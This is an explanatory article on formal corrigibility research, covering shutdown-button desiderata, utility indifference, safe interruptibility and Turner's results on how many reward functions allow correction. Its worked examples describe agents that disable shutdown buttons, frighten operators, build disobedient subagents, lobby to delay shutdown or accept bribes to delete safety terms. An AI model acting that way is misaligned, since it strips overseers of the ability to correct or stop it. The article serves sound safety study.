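# Formal definitions of corrigibility and whether they show it to be incompatible with rational agency

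## The claim under test and the tools for testing it

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down, and does not manipulate them. AI safety researchers would like artificial agents to have this property. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the term "corrigibility" its technical sense in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper written mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. They worried that programmers rarely write down a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt. With ordinary software this does little harm, because someone can stop the program and change it, but a sufficiently capable agent might act to prevent that. Part of corrigibility's appeal is that the designer need not specify everything people care about, only that the system stays open to correction. For this reason, Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more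 neutral target than human values.

Some researchers who wanted corrigibility came to believe that it is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with, or fits very badly with, the coherent pursuit of goals. Since 2015 they and others have proposed definitions exact enough to prove theorems about. Some theorems rule out corrigible agents under stated conditions, while other work offers constructions meant to satisfy a formal definition of corrigibility. The conclusions depend heavily on how each author defines "corrigible" and "rational".

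### The informal idea

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they give four criteria as a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
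4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

An agent that neither protects its off-switch nor interferes with it would partly meet the first criterion but fail the third. An agent that shuts down on command fails the fourth if it has already launched a copy of itself that has no off-switch.

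Soares and colleagues also cared about why an agent behaves well. Suppose programmers leave an agent's goal unchanged and add a penalty for deceiving them. If deception would still serve the goal, the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers' beliefs that the penalty doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues consider that search a design failure even if it finds nothing. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread. They want an agent with no incentive to resist in the first place, which is a stronger requirement than good behavior under observation.

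By default, an agent that maximises expected utility has an incentive to resist correction. Suppose its utility function is U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and its programmers want to replace U with U\*, the function they meant to give it. The future usually scores higher on U if the agent goes on maximising U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Learning that the programmers always intended U\* does not remove this reason, because U assigns no value to their intentions. The incentive is most direct in the case of shutdown, since an agent that is off can usually do little to increase U.

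### The anti-naturality claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and co-author of the 2015 paper, stated the stronger claim in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He wrote that corrigibility is "anti-natural" in a sense that makes it incredibly hard for an agent to exhibit coherent planning behaviour that corresponds to a willingness to let somebody else shut it off, without also giving the agent an incentive to manipulate that person into shutting it off. By coherent planning he meant behaviour that fits a "consistent utility function".

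It is easy to make an agent accept shutdown by rewarding it for being shut down, but this also gives it a reason to cause the shutdown, perhaps by frightening its operators. On Yudkowsky's account, the difficulty is making an agent that neither resists the shutdown button nor tries to get it pressed.

His wording is about utility functions, so it lends itself to mathematical study. A broader version of the claim is about how minds work. In the same chat, Yudkowsky imagined training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in some special contexts and then scaling it up. He predicted that its general grasp of arithmetic would override the patch, and that general planning ability would likewise override training against manipulation. MIRI's 2025 restatement, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, attributes the conflict to how general intelligence works, because solving hard problems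 means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is one more obstacle. Max Harms, a researcher who writes as Raelifin, similarly takes "anti-natural" to mean opposed to the useful ways of thinking that emerge when one selects for intelligence.

A theorem about utility functions cannot settle what training will produce, but the two are connected. The MIRI text argues that if there were a natural shape for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, one might hope to find a simple reflection of it in toy models, and that the failure to find one is a bad sign. By that reasoning, a clean formal solution should be a good sign, though how good would depend on its assumptions.

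### A small decision problem

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives rewards. "Markov" means the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

Imagine a robot that stocks a warehouse overnight. An operator stands beside its shutdown button and will press it with probability 0.4 if nothing interferes. The robot can wait, cut the button's wire, or press the button itself. The night ends in one of two states, Stocked or Off. The dynamics of the problem are the probabilities that each action leads to each state, and they include the operator's default behavior. Stocked earns a reward of 10. The table gives the expected reward of each action under three different rewards for Off.

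| Action | Chance of Stocked | Chance of Off | If Off earns 0 | If Off earns 10 | If Off earns 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Cut the wire | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. The robot faces only one situation here, so it has three policies, leaving aside randomising between them. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward, so there may be several optimal policies. Each policy also yields a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Waiting yields Stocked with probability 0.6 and Off with probability 0.4.

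When Off earns 0, the only optimal policy is to cut the wire. When it earns 12, the only optimal policy is to press the button. Waiting is optimal only when Off earns exactly 10, and then all three policies tie, so the rewards give no reason to prefer waiting to sabotage. No choice of rewards makes waiting the only optimal policy. If Stocked earns s and Off earns f, waiting earns 0.6s + 0.4f, a weighted average of what the other two actions earn, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

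This is a simple case of Yudkowsky's difficulty. It arises in this example because the rewards depend only on how the night ends and the robot can raise or lower the probability of shutdown without penalty.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The usual argument that a rational agent should maximise expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Soares and colleagues identify rational agents with the agents it describes. The theorem shows when numbers can represent preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1,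 Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

The theorem requires four things of her preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
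- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then giving both the same chance of turning into some third thing C does not reverse the ranking.

The expected utility of a lottery L is EU(L) = Σ p(o)·u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) is its utility. An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent finds lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when EU(M) ≥ EU(L). This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. An agent with such preferences is VNM-coherent, even if it never calculates expected utilities.

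The Independence axiom implies that the warehouse robot cannot strictly prefer waiting to both cutting the wire and pressing the button. Waiting gives a 0.6 chance of Stocked, the result of cutting the wire, and a 0.4 chance of Off, the result of pressing the button. If the robot finds Stocked at least as good as Off, it cannot strictly prefer that mixture to Stocked for certain. The same holds with Stocked and Off exchanged.

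Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires all four. The standard defence of Transitivity is the money pump. Say a person finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A, so she ends up with A again but less money. The economist Maurice Allais challenged Independence with a famous case. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so by Independence the preference should not flip.

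Completeness has the weakest support among philosophers. It is not obvious that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many hold that rationality governs only the judgments an agent actually makes. For economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses, Completeness follows from the definition, because she has to choose something. Whether an artificial agent could have incomplete preferences matters a good deal for shutdown.

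### What counts as an outcome

Whoever applies the theorem chooses the set of outcomes, and the axioms then constrain preferences over lotteries on that set. The choice of outcome set determines what a "consistent utility function" can express, and three choices recur in the literature on corrigibility.

A state-based utility function scores only the state reached. In the warehouse, the Off state gets the same score whoever pressed the button. Much of the argument about anti-naturality concerns agents of this type, which care about how the world ends up but not how it got there.

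A utility function over state-action pairs also scores the agent's action in each state and adds up these scores along the way. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for cutting the wire and 1 for pressing the button, while Stocked still earns 10. Waiting is now the only optimal policy when Off earns more than 7.5 and less than about 11.7. The single point of balance has become a range, and larger penalties widen it.

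A history-based utility function scores the entire sequence of states and actions, so it can express preferences that no sum of separate scores can. Suppose a night's work is worth 10 if the robot asked permission first and 0 if it did not, asking is worth nothing on its own, and the state of the warehouse keeps no record of the asking. Since work without asking earns 0 and asking without work earns 0, separate scores would have to add up to 0 for doing both. A history-based function can assign 10 to the sequence in which the robot asks and then works.

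Preferences are easier to make coherent when outcomes are described in more detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome defends Transitivity in this way. Someone's ranking of two cars may seem to change depending on which third car is on offer. If the comparison changes how she perceives a car, the description of that car should include the change. Otherwise, her ranking should stay the same. But with no limit on redescription, almost any pattern of choice can be made coherent, and if outcomes are complete histories, any behaviour is optimal under some utility function.

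### What would count as proof or refutation

Testing the anti-naturality claim formally requires defining corrigibility and rational agency in the same model. Then either a proof can show that no agent satisfies both definitions, or an example can show that one does. Nayebi takes this approach, beginning with a numbered definition that restates the five conditions Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button.

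A single example can refute a claim of impossibility, but Yudkowsky wrote "incredibly hard", and an example that depends on exact tuning, like the reward of 10 for Off, does not refute that. A theorem that most utility functions give an incentive to resist does not rule out a few that do not. Even a robust example does not show whether anyone could train a system to match it.

A formal definition of corrigibility may fail to capture the informal idea. Suppose the robot loses 20 points for cutting the wire and 20 for pressing the button, and Off earns 0. Waiting then earns 6 and the other two actions earn less than 0, so the robot is corrigible by a definition that mentions only those two forms of interference. If the robot can also talk the operator out of pressing the button, which lowers the chance of shutdown to 0.05, it will do so because that earns 9.5. It still meets the definition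 but fails the second of the original criteria. Narrow definitions are still useful. *Simplifying Corrigibility* proposes to define the property as only a lack of resistance to shutdown, and argues that almost everything else people want from corrigibility is not anti-natural.

The definition of rationality can be too strong or too weak. If it is too strong, an impossibility proof covers only agents that nobody has to build, such as those that rank every pair of lotteries or care only about final states. A definition that is too weak counts every pattern of behaviour as rational, so a proof that corrigibility is compatible with rationality becomes trivial.

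Soares and colleagues began with a minimal case of one agent, one shutdown button, and a utility function meant to make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without making it care whether anyone does.

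## The shutdown-button desiderata and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues set their problem in three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then decide whether to press the shutdown button, and the agent observes o, which reveals whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. It knows how likely each observation is after each first action, so it can foresee how a₁ will affect the chance of a press. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a history-based utility function, U(a₁, o, a₂).

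The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N, the normal one, states their own goals, possibly with errors. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
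4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The fifth desideratum excludes an agent that is safe only because it does nothing. The list is narrower than the informal idea of corrigibility because it covers only manipulation that affects the button and omits the informal criterion that the agent should repair or report a broken button.

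### Joining the two utility functions

The obvious combination scores the sequence by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S equals c if the agent shuts down after a press and a lower value if it carries on. The choice of c doesn't change the preferences U_S expresses on its own, but it strongly affects the agent's preferences when U_S is combined with U_N on a single scale.

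Suppose the warehouse robot again has a night's work worth 10 by U_N and faces a 0.4 chance of a press, but interference now carries a penalty and works only some of the time. The robot can hide the button, which loses work worth 1 and cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. It can also frighten the operator, which carries a penalty of 1 and raises the chance to 0.8. The last three columns of the table give the expected utility of each action for three values of c.

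| First action | Chance of a press | Value if no press | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Hide the button | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Frighten the operator | 0.8 | 9 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 17.8 |

The robot hides the button if c is below 7 and frightens the operator if c is above 10.5. The first two theorems in the paper generalise this calculation. If an action scores lower on U_N than the agent's default but makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action whenever c is below some threshold. If the lower-scoring action makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it whenever c is above some threshold. Soares and colleagues add that such actions need not be manipulative. An agent might put extra effort into making a subagent corrigible, which would reassure its programmers that they need not press the button.

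They consider a high value of c especially dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) argues that this problem is less serious than they suggest and defends building systems that seek shutdown. Such a system would push its off-button if given access to it.

The robot waits if c is between 7 and 10.5, but that range shrinks as interference lowers its utility by less. If hiding the button and frightening the operator each lower utility by only 0.1, c must be between 9.7 and 10.05 for the robot to wait. The programmers also have to choose c in advance. Suppose they choose 10, and the robot then receives a large order that makes the night's work worth 30. Hiding the button is now worth 27.1, while waiting is worth only 22.

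### The compensating term

Utility indifference makes the agent recalculate the balance itself. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

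In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U equals U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one. The compensating term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the expected value of U_N given that the agent takes a₁ and nobody presses the button. The first term of f adds the utility the agent could have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, which removes its reason to cause a press. The definition is not circular, because f does not depend on a₂. After a press, f is a constant, and the agent picks the second action that is best by U_S.

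To see that the incentive disappears, take the expected value of U after a press:

E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

This is also the expected value of U if there is no press. Because the two values are equal, their weighted average doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]. For the robot, waiting is now worth 10 and both kinds of interference are worth 9. Waiting would still be better if interfering reduced utility by only a thousandth of a point, but the options would tie if interfering didn't reduce it at all. When the large order arrives, f rises with it.

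The model fixes the agent's probabilities, so f is an ordinary function of a₁ and U is an ordinary function of the history. The agent is VNM-coherent over histories, it shuts down when told to, and it will not give up anything just to change the chance of a press. This construction would refute the anti-naturality claim if that claim meant only that no consistent utility function can have these effects.

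### What still fails

Soares and colleagues prove that, before it observes the button, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain the button won't be pressed. They use a coin toss to show how this can cause harm. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected value of 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and if the coin lands tails, the compensation still gives it the same utility as heads.

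This violates the third desideratum. The agent has no incentive merely to change the probability of a press, but it gains by choosing which outcomes a press will follow. If the coin were replaced by a sufficiently unlikely jackpot, the agent would take a wild gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed in every case except the best. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever the outcome is worse than it expected, so that the programmers press the button. The second desideratum fails too. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, the agent has an incentive to remove the arm, and if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after news that is good according to U_N, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

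The fourth desideratum fails outright. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower U_N by 0.01. Machines that keep running after a press would lower U_S by 1,000. The project is otherwise worth 10 by U_N, and a clean shutdown is worth 0 by U_S. With obedient machines, f is 9.99 and the agent expects 9.99 whether or not there is a press. With disobedient machines, U_S falls to −1,000 after a press but f rises to 1,010, so the agent expects 10 and chooses to make the machines disobedient. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S. By the same reasoning, it will not give up any U_N to keep its own shutdown mechanism working.

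*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a similar weakness in a cruder scheme. When the agent is shut down, this scheme gives it the utility it expected once it had reached the point where the button could stop it. Such an agent may still avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent without a button.

In the machinery case, a U_N-maximiser that expected no press would also save the 0.01, so the fifth desideratum, read strictly, requires what the fourth forbids. Soares and colleagues leave open how much of its resources an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behavior. If that behavior took priority over everything else, the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. They also assume that somebody has written U_S, which is hard to do. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machines at once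 could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

### What the paper proves

The negative theorems in *Corrigibility* cover only two specific combinations of U_N and U_S, though people often cite the paper as an impossibility theorem. For the simple combination, badly chosen values of c create bad incentives. For the combination with f, the agent will not give anything up to preserve its shutdown behavior. The coin example is a calculation that applies one of the positive theorems. Soares and colleagues then suggest, without proof, that perhaps no simple combination of this form can work, and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation. General impossibility results, including Nayebi's, came later.

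Whether one could prove that every utility function with the desired behavior has the same defects depends on what it means to maximise U_N before the agent knows whether the button will be pressed. If it means choosing a₁ to maximise the expected value of U_N given no press, then the desiderata already determine what the agent does in every situation, apart from ties. Any agent whose utility function satisfies them will build the arm, and the theorem is trivial. If it means something else, someone must first define it, and mathematics alone cannot settle which formal version of an informal desideratum people should accept.

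### Replacing conditioning with causation

The agent that builds the arm acts as though pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. The agent would then calculate what would happen if something kept the button from being pressed, instead of what is likely given that it isn't pressed.

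Jessica Taylor examined such a scheme in 2016, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A hidden three-sided die decides whether the button works. With a tiny probability ε an invisible mechanism holds the button up, with probability ε another mechanism pushes it down, and otherwise the button responds normally. The agent's utility function counts only the two rare cases, using the normal utility function when the button is held up and the shutdown one when it is pushed down. In those cases, force on the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to push it or guard it. The agent gathers resources, puts off important decisions until it has seen the button, and then follows whichever goal applies.

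Taylor found two problems. The first is that the agent acts as if the button's state were unrelated to what the operator wants. Suppose the operator is equally likely to want the button pressed or left alone, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays 2 if the button's state goes against her wishes and costs 1 if it matches them. If money is worth the same under both utility functions, the agent values the bet at 0.5 and accepts. In reality, the button's state goes against her wishes only with probability ε, so the agent almost always loses.

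The other problem is that if the button fails, people may try to destroy the agent by other means, perhaps with bombs. This is one of the two cases the agent cares about, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not resisting.

Taylor was unsure whether any version of indifference avoids these distortions. A later forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, presents a proof that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak indifference condition and a condition requiring sane bets between actions that leave the probability of shutdown the same. According to the post, the weak condition seems necessary for robust indifference. If it is, an agent cannot be robustly indifferent to shutdown and also bet sensibly in every case.

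*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) lists "effective disbelief" among the goals of indifference methods. This means making an agent behave as if some event would never happen.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different version of the problem, in which an agent learns from repeated experience and an operator sometimes interrupts it and later lets it continue. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where it often needs to stop to prevent collisions with other workers. If interruptions reduce its reward, the robot may learn to avoid the corridor or disable the button. A safely interruptible agent learns neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them.

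In their approach, an interruption overrides the agent's choice of action for a while. Whether this distorts learning depends on the algorithm. Suppose the corridor leads to a reward of 10 and a detour to a reward of 8, and on half the trips through the corridor the operator turns the robot back, so that it earns nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the value of an action from what the agent does next, so it values the corridor at about 5 and the robot comes to prefer the detour. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, so it still values the corridor at 10.

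Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). They also showed that even ideal learners that no computer could run can be safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

These results show that an agent can learn competently without learning to resist interruption. But the property covers only how interruptions affect what the agent learns to do. It does not require the agent to build interruptible subagents or repair a broken button.

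### A safety layer for an agent inside its world

Holtman (2020) proposes the most ambitious repair in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. He claims to meet all five desiderata with a layer that designers could add to any utility-maximising agent. His running example is an agent that runs a car factory. It gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After the press, it loses 2 for each petrol car. At each time step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps. In Holtman's simulations, an agent without the layer lobbies to delay the press, then switches to electric cars after it.

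Changing the rewards by hand stops the agent from lobbying only if the rewards balance exactly. At one level of lobbying power, the agent stops lobbying when an electric car earns exactly 2 after the button press. If the car earns 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, and if it earns 2.5, for an earlier one.

Holtman's compensating term is f = V_N − V_S. V_N is the total discounted future reward that an agent with the normal reward function could expect from the current state. V_S is the same quantity for an agent with the shutdown reward function. The agent receives f when the button is pressed and expects a further V_S from then on. Its total is V_S + V_N − V_S = V_N, so it gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed. With this term, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and never lobbies, at every level of lobbying power shown.

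Holtman's term calculates what to expect from the press onward, without conditioning on whether a press occurs. In the 2015 version, an agent certain that a press was coming would have to calculate what to expect given no press, which is undefined because that event has probability zero. Holtman's term also improves the gambling case. He simulated a gamble that doubles production for one step if the agent wins and stops it if the agent loses, with a small arm that presses the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 term gambles even when it has only a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent declines at 30% and 40%, but above 50% it gambles and is indifferent to the arm pressing the button. He concedes that this fails the third desideratum unless building the arm lowers the agent's utility.

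Holtman also puts the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else can alter it. In the 2015 model, nothing could damage the utility function, and he thinks this is partly why that agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behavior. His agent has an incentive to protect the shutdown part of its reward function whenever the button might be pressed, because a successor with an altered version would score worse under the original function.

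His proof establishes the first and fifth desiderata as exact equalities. Before a press, the agent chooses the same action as one with the normal reward function, including any safety penalty the designers add to it. After a press, it chooses the same action as one with the shutdown reward function. The proof needs three conditions:

- In every state of the world, the agent's best action leaves its reward function intact, and so does the best action of an agent with either of the two component functions.
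- A reward function gives the same score whichever reward function the agent carries.
- The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent carries.

In Holtman's example of the first condition failing, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting f, and the agent accepts a bribe worth 6. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for altering its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000. But too large a penalty would make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, or give in to barely credible threats.

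If the third condition fails, the agent can gain by building a device that detects the shutdown reward function and sabotages electric car production. The device lowers V_S, which f subtracts, so the compensation goes up. The wiki entry *Utility indifference* credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with the general warning never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function. Holtman gives a revised term that needs only a version of the first condition.

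The other desiderata depend on design measures and argument. To meet the second and third, designers must ensure that the agent loses something by pressing or disabling the button, and that the normal reward function gives it no separate reason to do either. In one simulation, a 1% gain in car production is enough to make the agent press or disable the button.

To meet the fourth desideratum, Holtman adds a large penalty for letting the world reach a state in which an agent with the shutdown reward function could achieve too little. The agent then stops building unstoppable petrol-car lines. It also uses resources to preserve equipment that it will need after the button is pressed, which Holtman counts as a sixth desideratum. The penalty does not cover a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward function counts finished cars. For that case, he relies on the expectation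 that advanced agents will usually want subagents they can redirect.

The agent still plans as if no press will come. In one simulation, it spends the last step before the press improving a petrol line it will never use. Holtman also reports a case from his later work in which an agent that provably satisfies all six desiderata may still lobby for other reasons.

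## Turner's VNM-incoherence result

The negative theorems of Soares and colleagues cover only two combined utility functions. In 2021 Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to cover every reward function of a given kind. He had looked for a formal analysis of Yudkowsky's anti-naturality claim and found none, so he built an environment small enough to check by hand. He called an agent corrigible if it lets people change its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them.

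### Three letters and a disable action

The agent starts at B, with A to its left and C to its right, and plans over ten time steps. It receives a single reward, which depends on its final state. People intend to correct it at the first time step. Before they do, the agent can move left, move right, stay, or take a "disable" action that prevents the correction.

If the agent disables the correction, it enters red copies of the three letters and can move freely among them, with enough time to reach any of them before the episode ends. If it does anything else, people replace its policy with one they chose, such as "go to A". It then enters blue copies of the letters, where every path leads to A whatever the agent chooses. The final state shows whether people corrected the agent, by its colour, and where the agent ended up, by its letter.

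Turner avoids the difficult question of how an agent should reason about changes to itself. His agent treats it as a fact about its environment that, once people correct it, it will have to follow the new policy. Its first decision therefore almost entirely determines the outcome. Accepting correction leads to blue A, and disabling correction leads to whichever red letter has the highest utility.

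Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to a policy if at least one of its optimal policies accepts the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. If R(s) is the reward for ending in state s, the conditions for "go to A" are:

- Weakly corrigible: R(blue A) ≥ max(R(red A), R(red B), R(red C)).
- Strictly corrigible: R(blue A) > max(R(red A), R(red B), R(red C)).

Suppose blue A is worth 5 and the red letters A, B and C are worth 5, 3 and 1. The agent is weakly corrigible to "go to A", since it does equally well whether it accepts the correction or disables it and walks to red A. If blue A were worth 6, the agent would be strictly corrigible.

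Both definitions cover only one correction at one moment. They don't cover repairing a broken off-switch or building corrigible successors, and Turner addresses manipulation only by changing the dynamics. They also cover only whether the agent accepts a given policy, but Turner later built a measure on the same model that quantifies people's influence in bits.

### How many reward functions allow the correction

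Suppose first that the reward can depend on colour. The agent can end in blue A, red A, red B or red C. It can't reach blue B or blue C because people send it to A. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, to the four reachable states. Accepting the correction is strictly optimal only if blue A has the highest reward, which happens in 6 of the 24 arrangements, or 1/4.

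For other sets of rewards, the share can be lower but never higher. If the rewards are 4, 4, 2 and 1, some red letter always has at least as high a reward as blue A, so no arrangement makes the agent strictly corrigible. With n letters instead of three, the share is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 letters.

A swapping argument gives the same bound and extends to much larger environments. In any arrangement that makes the agent strictly corrigible, blue A has the highest reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of red A, red B or red C gives three different arrangements. In each, a red letter has the highest reward and the agent disables the correction. Every arrangement that favours correction therefore has three counterparts that favour preventing it.

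The count changes if the reward depends only on the letter, because blue A and red A then have the same reward and only three rewards are left to arrange. An agent that disables the correction and walks to red A gets the same reward as it would have by accepting the correction. Accepting is therefore never strictly optimal, and the share of strictly corrigible arrangements is zero. Turner gives a bound of 1/3 for this case and at first states it as a bound on how often accepting is strictly optimal.

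The figure of 1/3 can apply only to weak corrigibility, and Turner adds that corrigibility will be weak in this case. The figure also requires a single highest reward. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, A gets the 3 in two of the six arrangements, which gives the 1/3. With rewards of 3, 3 and 1, the agent is weakly corrigible to "go to A" in 2/3 of the arrangements, and with three equal rewards it is weakly corrigible in all of them.

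All these counts assume that people will send the agent to A whatever it does beforehand. Turner identifies this as his most important simplification. Suppose instead that people send the agent to A if its first move was to go left, to B if it stayed put and to C if it went right. The agent can now reach three blue endings as well as three red ones. If the reward depends on colour and all six rewards differ, a blue ending has the highest reward in half of the arrangements, compared with a quarter before. If the agent could reach only two blue endings, the share would be 2/5.

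More varied corrections thus weaken the agent's incentive to disable correction, because one of them is more likely to suit its original goal, but they do not give people more control. If blue C has the highest reward, the agent goes right so that people will send it to C. Turner concludes that the two problems have a common cause. Few reward functions make an agent accept whatever correction people choose, and many may give it a reason to steer people towards a correction that suits its goal.

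### From a share of permutations to a probability

The bound of 1/4 applies to the share of arrangements in which the agent accepts correction. It applies to the probability that an actual agent accepts correction only if all the arrangements are equally likely. They would be equally likely if someone drew the reward for each ending independently from the same distribution, but designers do not choose rewards that way. For example, a designer who assigns 10 to blue A and 0 to everything else deliberately picks an arrangement from the corrigible minority.

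The share also depends on how finely one describes the endings. Suppose the agent can choose to end at red A with the lights on or off, and the two versions may have different rewards. There are now five endings to arrange, and the bound falls from 1/4 to 1/5, although the correction is the same.

The earlier theory behind these counts, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), makes the dependence on prior beliefs explicit by defining the probability that an action is optimal relative to a distribution over reward functions. In the paper's example, an agent can go left or right, and going right leaves it more options. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that assigns 1 to the first state on the left and 0 to every other state, going left is optimal with probability 1. The tendency to keep options open holds for most distributions,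 with "most" again defined using permutations, but some distributions reverse it.

Whether the counts predict anything about a trained system thus depends on which goals training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not a random choice from all possible reward functions. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal.

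Their illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new state, where one action is certain to shut it down. The shutdown state gives its reward once. The other actions lead to further states, including some that the agent can keep returning to, called recurrent states. The agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

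Suppose an agent can either shut down for a reward of 6 or go to a depot and stay there for a reward of 2 at every step. If γ is 0.6, staying is worth 2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 2 and staying is worth 6 × 2.5 = 15, so the agent avoids shutdown.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let shutdown give reward x and a recurrent state give reward y, both positive, and let V be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state. V exceeds 1 if γ is high enough. If shutting down is optimal, then x ≥ yV, so x > y. Swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state worth xV and shutdown worth y. Since xV > x > y, shutdown is no longer optimal.

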